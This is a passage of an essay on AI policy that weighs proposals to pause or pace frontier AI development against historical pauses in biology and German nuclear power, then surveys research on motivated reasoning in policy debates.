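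Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants development to slow down without stopping. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that "third party evaluators", working inside each company with much the same access as employees, confirm it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, outlined a law under which the government could block a model that would "present an unacceptable risk to the public", so officials would have to establish the danger. A separate waiting period, which would require no proof, would bar a company for 60 to 90 days from using a much more capable model to improve its future models.

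Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a judgment Anthropic would make itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote the first essay.

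On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the laboratories would "prove their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold". The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew. The laboratories would carry the burden of proof, because any laboratory with inconclusive evidence would have to stop at the limit. Much would depend on who judged the evidence. If the laboratories judged one another, each might accept a rival's weak proof in the hope of the same leniency later.

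The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that governments do not pause most new technologies, so "the burden of proof is on those who advocate for such a moratorium". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks people who keep building something that might kill everyone need "a damn good reason".

### A pause can end and a catastrophe cannot

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, puts the argument from irreversibility bluntly. She thinks the stakes of overregulating AI are minuscule compared with those of underregulating it, because overregulation mostly means delay. She also sees little risk that a society which stopped AI would fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames, for fear of never getting warm again.

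The strength of the argument depends on how likely the pause is to become permanent. Suppose that safe advanced AI is worth 100 units, a catastrophe leaves nothing, and a temporary pause costs 2 units in delay. Write p₀ for the chance of catastrophe without a pause, p₁ for the chance after one, q for the chance that development never resumes, and s for the value of a world that never builds advanced AI. Going ahead is worth:

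100 × (1 − p₀)

Pausing is worth:

(1 − q) × [100 × (1 − p₁) − 2] + q × s

Some invented values show how much permanence the argument can tolerate:

| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | After a pause | Value of a world without advanced AI | Pausing is better if the chance of never resuming is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 20 | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 80 | 23% |
| 50% | 25% | 20 | 43% |

Someone who puts the danger at 50% can support a pause despite a large risk that it never ends. Someone who puts it at 10%, and thinks a world without advanced AI would be much worse than one with it, has to be almost certain that development would resume. All three rows assume that a pause halves the danger. If it did not reduce the danger at all, it would not be worthwhile in any row, however easy it was to end.

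### What a pause might make permanent

wolajacy (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause may not end. The post attributes AI progress to improving chips and growing investment. Investment depends on the mood of the markets, so progress would be hard to restart once momentum was lost, and "a pause probably equals an AI winter". wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, since without it everyone now alive will die anyway.

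However, wolajacy expects chips to keep improving during the winter, which suggests a long delay, but not that superintelligence would never arrive. Critics also worry about the opposite outcome, an "overhang" in which progress builds up unused during a pause and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it. Carlsmith (2026) lists this danger in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The two worries conflict, because a collapse in investment would leave fewer chips and less research to build up.

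Delay also causes deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a quarter of those deaths, a two-year delay would cause 30 million deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. If it would prevent all of them, the delay would cause 120 million, or 1.5%. So, counting every death equally, a two-year pause would prevent more deaths among people now alive than it caused if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. A 20-year pause would have to lower the risk by more than 15 points. This objection is therefore fairly easy to answer for short pauses, if they reduce the risk at all, but may not be for long ones.

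The most serious reply is that a pause could also cause something irreversible. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies need a lead over their rivals to afford costly safety measures, so if the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views.) Anthropic gave a similar warning in June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). It wanted developers to establish a way to slow down or pause, but feared that stopping alone could leave the field to less cautious companies. A pause by one country also raises the fear that an authoritarian government would take a lead that nobody could reverse.

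People who want a pause often answer that they are proposing a mutual one. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that the United States and China pause together, while the opponent keeps objecting to a unilateral pause. A mutual pause meets the objection about rivals but needs enforcement, and *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that global enforcement would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Carlsmith, who supports having the option to restrain AI, also worries most that international restraint would concentrate power or cede ground to authoritarian states. If those dangers are plausible, pausing and not pausing both risk a permanent mistake, and irreversibility alone cannot settle which side gets the benefit of the doubt.

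A society may also accept a pause only once, so the timing matters. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are much more informative, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants an agreement with China, and wants the United States to pause as soon as possible to show that it is serious.

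### Alexander and Irving on stopping alone

Around the beginning of November 2026, Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view that companies, their employees and whole countries should stop even if others carry on. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he objects that this view offers "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Alexander later wrote, in a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that his first choice is a pause that every government and company joins. His second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety.

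Alexander objects to stopping alone because it would damage the fallback if no wider agreement came. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises that fallback in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the safety-minded companies would race to build a lead, stop together just before AI became dangerously superintelligent, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before anyone else caught up. Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the plan depends on each company's belief that it is one of the good ones. A company that is wrong about this could race ahead just as effectively.

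In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replied to Alexander on 3 November that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that one leading company announce a stop to its frontier training, and perhaps to its smaller experiments on new capabilities. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and move staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If others did not pause in response, it would resume training. This answers Alexander's complaint that there is no plan for a continuing race, and it limits how much of its lead the company could lose.

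A conditional pause would also produce new evidence. While every company keeps training, no company can observe how its rivals would respond if it stopped. A company that stopped could see whether its rivals slowed down, although it might not be able to tell why.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its main rival would follow if it paused. A rival that meant to follow would visibly slow down within three months 60% of the time, and a rival that did not would slow down for its own reasons 10% of the time. If the rival slows down, the company's estimate rises to 72%. If the rival does not, the estimate falls to 16%, and the company has to decide whether three months was too short. The events of 30 November show how hard a slowdown would be to interpret. That day Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls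 for AI guardrails in new essay*), and Altman and Brockman called for shared limits. An outsider could not tell whether either company had influenced the other.

Irving sees this difficulty. He argues that persuading companies to accept a conditional pause is not simply easier than persuading them to pause, because they would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do. A company could make the promise more credible by stating in advance what it would count as a rival joining the pause, such as a public commitment confirmed by outside evaluators, and when it would resume if rivals did not join. A rival that carried on could then expect to gain only a few months before the company resumed.

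Lifland's plan for the United States has the same structure. The country would pause first, try very hard to reach an agreement with China, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. The stakes and the risk of misreading the other side are both higher than for one company.

### Pauses that ended, and one that did not

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses. The pause would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. It was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows researchers kept to it.

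The moratorium ended after seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched the estimated danger, but that the riskiest experiments should wait. They had little data on the hazards, so they relied on their own judgement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. Important evidence came after work resumed, when NIH researchers reported in 1979 that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus hardly ever infected mice. NIH then continued to relax its rules.

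Investment also arrived after this pause. The biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976, its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the insulin went on sale in 1982. Nobody has a good estimate of how much earlier these steps would have come without the moratorium. The comparison with AI is weak because the moratorium affected a small community of scientists and hardly any commercial money.

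The second American pause in biology lasted much longer. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Officials later exempted some projects. The government commissioned an analysis of risks and benefits, but data on laboratory accidents were so poor that the analysts mostly compared the experiments with ordinary work on the same viruses and did not try to estimate how likely a pandemic was.

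The pause ended in December 2017, after three years and two months, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review process. Researchers had to satisfy an expert panel that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would answer the same question. The government had put the burden of proof on the researchers for each project, without having shown that the work was safe. Two prominent bird-flu projects received approval only around the end of 2018, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to dangerous gain-of-function funding. Nobody has measured what science lost during the pause or whether it prevented an outbreak.

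Germany's pause on nuclear power is the best-measured case and the clearest counterexample to the assumption that pauses end. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government announced a three-month moratorium and took the oldest reactors offline. That summer parliament closed them for good and set dates for closing the rest. The last three shut down in April 2023. Operators have been dismantling the reactors, so reversing the decision would now be extremely expensive.

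Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors closed in 2011 had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records to predict how much each power plant would generate in given conditions, such as the level of demand, and compared its predictions with and without the phase-out. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists estimated that air pollution from the extra fossil fuel killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out cost society about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from those deaths. The 2022 journal version lowered the annual cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion.

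Their method worked because a power grid has many plants and thousands of hours of operation, and because engineers understand how plants replace one another. Even so, the economists could use the model to estimate only the harm from closing the reactors. For the benefit, a lower risk of a nuclear accident, they had to rely on other estimates of how likely and how costly an accident would be. They concluded that the phase-out cost far more than it saved. A similar calculation would probably be impossible for an AI pause, since nobody has a comparable model of how research turns into new capabilities.

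These three cases do not show how often pauses become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) uses different examples, the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that people pass to their children, and it is unclear whether governments will ever lift them. But a ban may last because most people still want it. That also partly explains the German case, since an earlier government had already decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Barnett needs an example of a ban that persists after people have good reason to end it.

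The organisers of the two biology pauses set up a process to decide how the work could safely resume, which Germany's moratorium lacked. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but doesn't specify who would judge whether they had been met, which makes a permanent ban more likely. Carlsmith thinks approving a restart would be harder than ordering a halt, because an international body might need to see the participating countries' secret algorithms to judge whether the next step was safe.

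### Designing a pause so that its effects can be seen

A pause could produce useful evidence about its near-term effects. Before it began, companies could publish what they expected to achieve in safety research with and without it, and what results would justify resuming. They could not then change their goals to suit the results. Embedded evaluators could record whether the companies kept to the pause and what they did with the time.

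So far, estimates of the delay come from models. Lifland's group projects that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is testing a 14-day waiting period, and Lifland expects that keeping it throughout a period of very fast progress would delay automation by about two weeks. Anthropic also delayed a training run by six weeks, but he estimates that this pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continued. These figures are more useful than a general claim that a pause "buys time", but they depend on the group's model of AI progress, and real companies might react differently.

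Any pause that limits capabilities also needs a way of measuring them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. A lower score is better. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a logarithmic scale and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models score below 0.8. Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear there. If the scale uses natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gives to the right next piece is:

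e^(−score)

That is 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for a model scoring 0.76. A small difference in the score can therefore mean a large difference in what a model can do, so laboratories would have to measure the score precisely and on the same text.

A limit on perplexity would have weaknesses. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, so it may miss abilities gained from later training or tools. A laboratory could also make its model look weaker than it is by training it on less of the kind of text used in the test. And a limit might push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Their models might then become much more dangerous while staying within the limit.

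Outside evaluators could check how serious these weaknesses are by taking models with similar perplexity from several companies and comparing how well they carry out hacking or research tasks. If the results differed widely, perplexity alone would be a poor basis for a limit.

Lifland would instead cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because he doubts that anyone can yet judge the safety evidence reliably. A cap is easier to check, but Carlsmith warns that better algorithms would let any computing power that escaped the cap do more and more.

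Cheating would be easier to detect if the chips were different. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report by a group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The report considers a world whose leaders would pause if they could trust others to do the same or detect cheating in time. Factories would stop making chips that can train advanced models. Over time, governments would replace most or all of the existing ones with chips that can run approved models but are of little practical use for training new ones. The group thinks such a pause could last at least a decade.

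A pause of this kind would be much easier to verify than a promise to stop research, but harder to undo, because the world would have to rebuild its stock of training chips. A treaty could keep some factories ready to switch back, but that would make it easier for a country to cheat.

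## How motivated reasoning uses the uncertainty

The disputes over chips, open models and pauses all depend on estimates of what would have happened otherwise, and the people making these estimates usually hope for a particular answer. Some would lose money if the other side were right, and others would have to admit they had campaigned for the wrong thing.

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to be accurate use the methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the methods most likely to produce it. But they still need a justification that seems reasonable. Someone who wants to believe that a bridge is safe has to stop believing it when the bridge collapses. Nobody can observe how good Chinese AI would be without the chip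 controls, so people on either side can go on finding reasonable-sounding justifications.

### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

In 1991 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich wrote that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and look for evidence in its favour, but ask "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one and look for a flaw. They can nearly always find what they are looking for. In a policy debate, this habit leads people to set the burden of proof according to the conclusion they want, as when Casado asked for much less evidence about chip restrictions than about AI regulation.

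Demanding more evidence for one claim than for another can be reasonable. A burdensome restriction needs a stronger case than a light one, and a surprising claim needs more support than an expected one. The demand is biased when people set the standard by whether they would like the claim to be true.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were. Each student learned whether they had scored low or high, then read about a supposed study of monks and rabbis. Some students read the hypothesis that everyone with a low score had died early, and others read the same hypothesis about high scores. They were shown four cards, each representing one man, labelled "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", with the man's other result on the back.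 The students had to choose two cards to turn over to test the hypothesis.

The right cards are "low" and "late death", because only a low scorer who died late can disprove the claim. People usually overlook "late death". Of the 24 students whose own scores would put them at risk of an early death if the claim were true, 11 chose correctly, compared with two of the other 20.

In one experiment, students tested a claim better when they wanted to reject it. People should ask "Must I believe this?" of welcome claims as well as unwelcome ones. To test whether AI laboratories always fall behind when they are short of chips, a researcher should look at laboratories that kept up and check whether any were short of chips. A supporter of chip controls is more likely to look at those that fell behind. The experiment was small, but it gives a reason to let opponents check each other's evidence.

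### Whether skill with numbers helps

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and three colleagues (2017) tested whether people who are good with numbers resist this bias. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. These results favour not using the cream, since 75% of users improved compared with 84% of the others, but many people conclude that it works because 223 is the largest number. Some participants saw the same numbers as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime falling in some cities and rising in others. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some people, which reversed the correct answer.

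Of the participants, 59% got the answer wrong. Political views meaningfully affected the answers about guns but not those about the skin cream. Among people with weak numerical skills, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. Among people with strong skills, the difference was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that the numerate participants did the harder arithmetic mainly when their first impression was unwelcome. If so, AI policy has a serious problem, because most people who argue about it are skilled with evidence.

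Later studies mostly did not find that numerical skill makes the bias worse. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five topics, including guns, immigration and taxes. Kahan had suggested that earlier replications failed because their samples did not represent typical Americans, so the new team consulted one of the original researchers before choosing its sample. People with stronger numerical skills did better whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. But whatever their skill, participants were on average 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Most of that difference remained after the team accounted for what people already believed about the topic.

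Stagnaro and colleagues counted one earlier replication that had succeeded, six that had failed and three with mixed results. Such counts depend on what a replication has to reproduce. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) studied 746 Western Europeans' views on immigration and reported that they had reproduced the effect, although they found no greater polarisation among the highly numerate. Stagnaro and colleagues list the published version of the paper among the failures.

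More skilled analysts should therefore produce better estimates of what AI policies do, but they will probably still lean towards their own side. These experiments studied political loyalties, while in AI policy an employer, a funder or colleagues may matter more than a party. Members of both parties on the House committee, for example, voted unanimously for a report on the chip controls.

### Excuses about what nearly happened

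In a 1998 paper, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts on world politics rejected the suggestion that history could easily have gone differently when it threatened their preferred explanation of the past. In a second study, he asked experts for forecasts and questioned them again after the events. Those whose forecasts had failed readily accepted that history could have gone differently when this meant they had nearly been right. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions.

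Such an excuse may be true. Someone who forecast that Quebec would leave Canada could fairly point out that the 1995 referendum failed by about one percentage point. But an expert who forecast the opposite might say that the vote was never really in doubt.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes a related defence, in which forecasters say that the predicted event will still happen eventually. People on all sides of the AI disputes can use it. Supporters of chip controls can say that the effects will appear once China's stockpiles run out, and critics can say that China will soon make all the chips it needs. People who expect a catastrophe or a stall in AI progress can say that it has not happened yet. Any of them may turn out to be right, but others cannot check a claim until it has a date. Vague wording also makes claims hard to check, since "might happen" can mean a probability of 10%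 or 90%.

Opposing sides can both feel vindicated by an event that neither predicted. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that in the 1980s American liberals feared Ronald Reagan was pushing the Soviet Union into a harder line, while conservatives thought the Soviet Union could not change. Neither expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Conservatives then said American pressure had forced the Soviets to change, and liberals also found a way to feel they had been right.

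Imagined alternatives also affect how people judge dishonesty. In three experiments published in 2018, the psychologist Daniel Effron asked a total of 2,783 participants to judge political statements that they knew to be false. Some first thought about how a statement could have been true in other circumstances. When the falsehood suited their politics, this made telling it seem less unethical, and they judged the politician who told it less harshly. When it did not suit them, the effect was smaller and less reliable, partly because they found the imagined circumstances implausible.

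In *It Might Become True*, Helgason and Effron (2022) found across six studies with 3,607 participants that people were more lenient about a falsehood after imagining how it might become true. In the review *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency*, Effron and two co-authors (2024) conclude that people imagine whatever alternative justifies the judgement they prefer.

These experiments were about lies, not failed policies, so they apply to AI by analogy, but the excuses seem similar. An official can say that a control would have worked if America's allies had joined it, and a company can say that its safety plan would have worked if its rivals had not rushed. Listeners who already favour the control or the company are likely to find these claims more plausible than other listeners do.

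### Reading one Chinese model two ways

A strong Chinese model such as Kimi K3 can seem to support either side, and so could a weak one:

| | If Chinese models are strong | If Chinese models are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter of chip controls | China would be even further ahead without the controls, so tighten them | The controls are working, so keep them |
| Critic of chip controls | The controls have failed, so lift them | China was never a serious rival, so lift them |

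Each answer is plausible, but someone who would give both answers in a row is not learning anything from Chinese models. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that the controls are slowing China substantially. A strong Chinese model by mid-2026 would be 40% likely if they are and 70% likely if they are not. After a strong model, the person's estimate should fall to 36%, and after a weak one it should rise to 67%. Before the result is known, the chance of a strong model is 55%, and the two later estimates must average out to the present one:

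0.55 × 36% + 0.45 × 67% ≈ 50%

Anyone who would have treated a weak Chinese model as evidence that the controls work has to treat a strong one as evidence against them. Likewise, critics who say K3 shows that the controls failed have to accept that a much weaker K3 would have been evidence that they were succeeding.

A supporter of chip export controls can lower their estimate of how well the controls work and still want tighter ones, if there is separate evidence that a particular loophole explains the result. The fact that Chinese companies rented chips abroad was evidence of this kind. Without such evidence, "the controls were too weak" is an excuse that would fit any result.

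### The tobacco industry's demands for proof

Companies can use public campaigns to encourage people to ask "Must I believe this?" By the early 1950s, researchers in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 the American cigarette companies claimed in a newspaper advertisement that there was no proof cigarettes caused the disease, and promised to pay for research. They said for decades afterwards that the question was still open, and in a 1969 memo, one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, called doubt "our product."

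Casper and colleagues call this the "deny and delay" playbook. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence", a year after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. They place the quotation next to a 2024 letter against California's SB 1047 and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The wording is similar, but an argument that was wrong about tobacco could be right about something else, so readers have to check each claim against the evidence available at the time.

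S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign, later wrote that demanding scientific proof was "usually the first reaction of the guilty". Green also thought such a demand always led to inaction. That is too strong, because the US government has demanded proof from drug companies since 1962, which has kept unproven drugs off the market.

Doubt was useful to cigarette companies because cigarettes could stay on sale until somebody proved they were harmful. If the companies had needed approval to sell cigarettes, they would have had a reason to exaggerate the evidence of safety instead. People who benefit from the default have a reason to exaggerate doubt, while people who want to change it have a reason to exaggerate certainty. A company that is already allowed to publish its model's weights gains from doubt about whether publishing them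 is dangerous. An official defending an export control already in force gains from doubt about whether it has failed.

The tobacco companies also knew more than they admitted, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for decades. Demanding evidence while withholding it or obstructing its collection is a bad sign. Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, demanded evidence and supported making companies disclose it.

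### Undisclosed ties

Casper and colleagues reported that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose five of its seventeen authors' ties to for-profit companies, and accused the group of hiding conflicts of interest. One of the five was the vice president of AI research at Meta. The others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect, including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. In October 2024 the article gained a disclaimer that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the piece reflected only their personal views. The disclaimer did not name the companies, so Casper and colleagues considered the conflicts still undisclosed.

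The criticism of the disclosure is fair. The article's advice on how much evidence a law should need relied on policymakers trusting its authors' judgement, and readers might have viewed that advice differently if they had known who stood to gain. The accusation is a weaker reason to reject the article's argument, because it does not apply to the other twelve authors, and Meta's vice president was supporting transparency requirements that Meta would have to meet.

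Industry ties are too common to be a simple test of whom to believe. Casper and colleagues cite research that found that the large majority of computer science professors had at some point received money from big technology companies or worked for them. Excluding them all would remove most of the people who understand the technology. Naming the company and the person's role lets readers decide how much weight to give the tie.

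### Who gains from which conclusion

Chip sellers have the most obvious interest. Nvidia lost sales in China because of the export controls, so Jensen Huang had a motive to believe that the controls also strengthened Chinese competitors, although independent evidence supports part of that belief.

AI companies can gain from rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. Anthropic supports tight chip controls, which hold back Chinese competitors. A law against publishing model weights would burden Meta and Moonshot, which have gained users by publishing theirs, but not companies that never publish them. OpenAI's proposed limits on capability could make it harder for smaller companies to catch up, depending on how the laboratories designed them.

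Some of this money goes into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The spending shows which policies each donor supports, but not who is right about the effects of regulation.

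Security officials, like drug regulators, want to avoid blame for harm they failed to prevent, though they do not usually profit from a restriction. They may also want to keep powers they already have. The Commerce Department partly assesses its own chip controls through CAISI.

Organisations that work to prevent an AI catastrophe would have less reason to exist, and would find it harder to raise money, if the risk turned out to be small. A few donors pay for much of the field, so researchers may hesitate to publish results that those donors would dislike. Donors can also have conflicting interests. For example, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has paid for a large share of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic.

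People who campaign for a pause often have little money at stake, but they may have built their reputations and friendships around the belief that AI is extremely dangerous. People who have spent years mocking that belief may have built theirs around rejecting it. Opponents of a pause can also have money at stake, and some hope that AI will cure a disease they or their relatives have.

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

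Every camp has a motive, so pointing one out cannot settle who is right. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid adviser to British tobacco manufacturers, argued that some inherited trait might cause people both to smoke and to develop cancer. The objection was reasonable because no one had run a randomised trial of smoking. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues gave a much stronger answer than pointing to Fisher's fee. They showed that if smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, a hidden trait that fully explained the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a trait.

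Motives matter more when others cannot check the evidence. Anyone can check Cornfield's arithmetic, whoever paid for it, but outsiders cannot check Moonshot's claim that losing its overseas computing would double the time between its releases. It is sensible to discount that claim until records confirm it. A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a company reports a danger in its own product.

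Accusing others of bias can itself be a form of motivated reasoning. In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan notes that even expert scientists sometimes assess evidence to fit the conclusions they prefer. Kahan adds that this should make people humble, unless they notice the tendency only in those who disagree with them.

### Checks that work on anyone

People can guard against motivated reasoning by stating in advance what would count against their view. Before Nvidia's H200 chips reach China, a supporter of export controls could predict how much the gap between Chinese and American models will shrink within a year, and say what would make the test unfair. If the prediction fails, an excuse is more convincing if the supporter named it beforehand.

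People can check for motivated reasoning by asking whether they would accept the same kind of evidence if it favored the other side. Supporters of chip export controls who cite Moonshot's complaints about a shortage as evidence that the controls work should ask whether they would trust Moonshot if it said the controls made no difference. Critics who cite Chinese investment announcements as proof that the controls backfired should ask whether they would accept an American chipmaker's press release as proof that the controls helped.

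Some evidence suggests that imagining the opposite result reduces bias in judging studies. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty studies of whether it deters murder. They told some students to be as objective as possible, which did not reduce the bias. They told others to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, which did reduce it.

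People can also publish forecasts with a probability and a date. The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. If someone forecasts a 70% chance that the gap will shrink to less than four months, and it does, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. A forecast of 30% would score 0.49. Exaggerating makes the score worse on average. A person who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

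Forecasting scores show whose understanding of Chinese AI has been reliable so far, and that is a reason to give more weight to that person's estimate of what would have happened under a different policy. But the scores do not measure a policy's effect, because a forecast can be scored only against what happens under the policy the government adopts.

Even people who accept these checks may not come to agree soon. In *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*, Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and five others (2025) brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group's median estimate was a 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other during the discussions. The participants then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. They expected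 the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one. Governments will have to make many decisions about AI before 2030.
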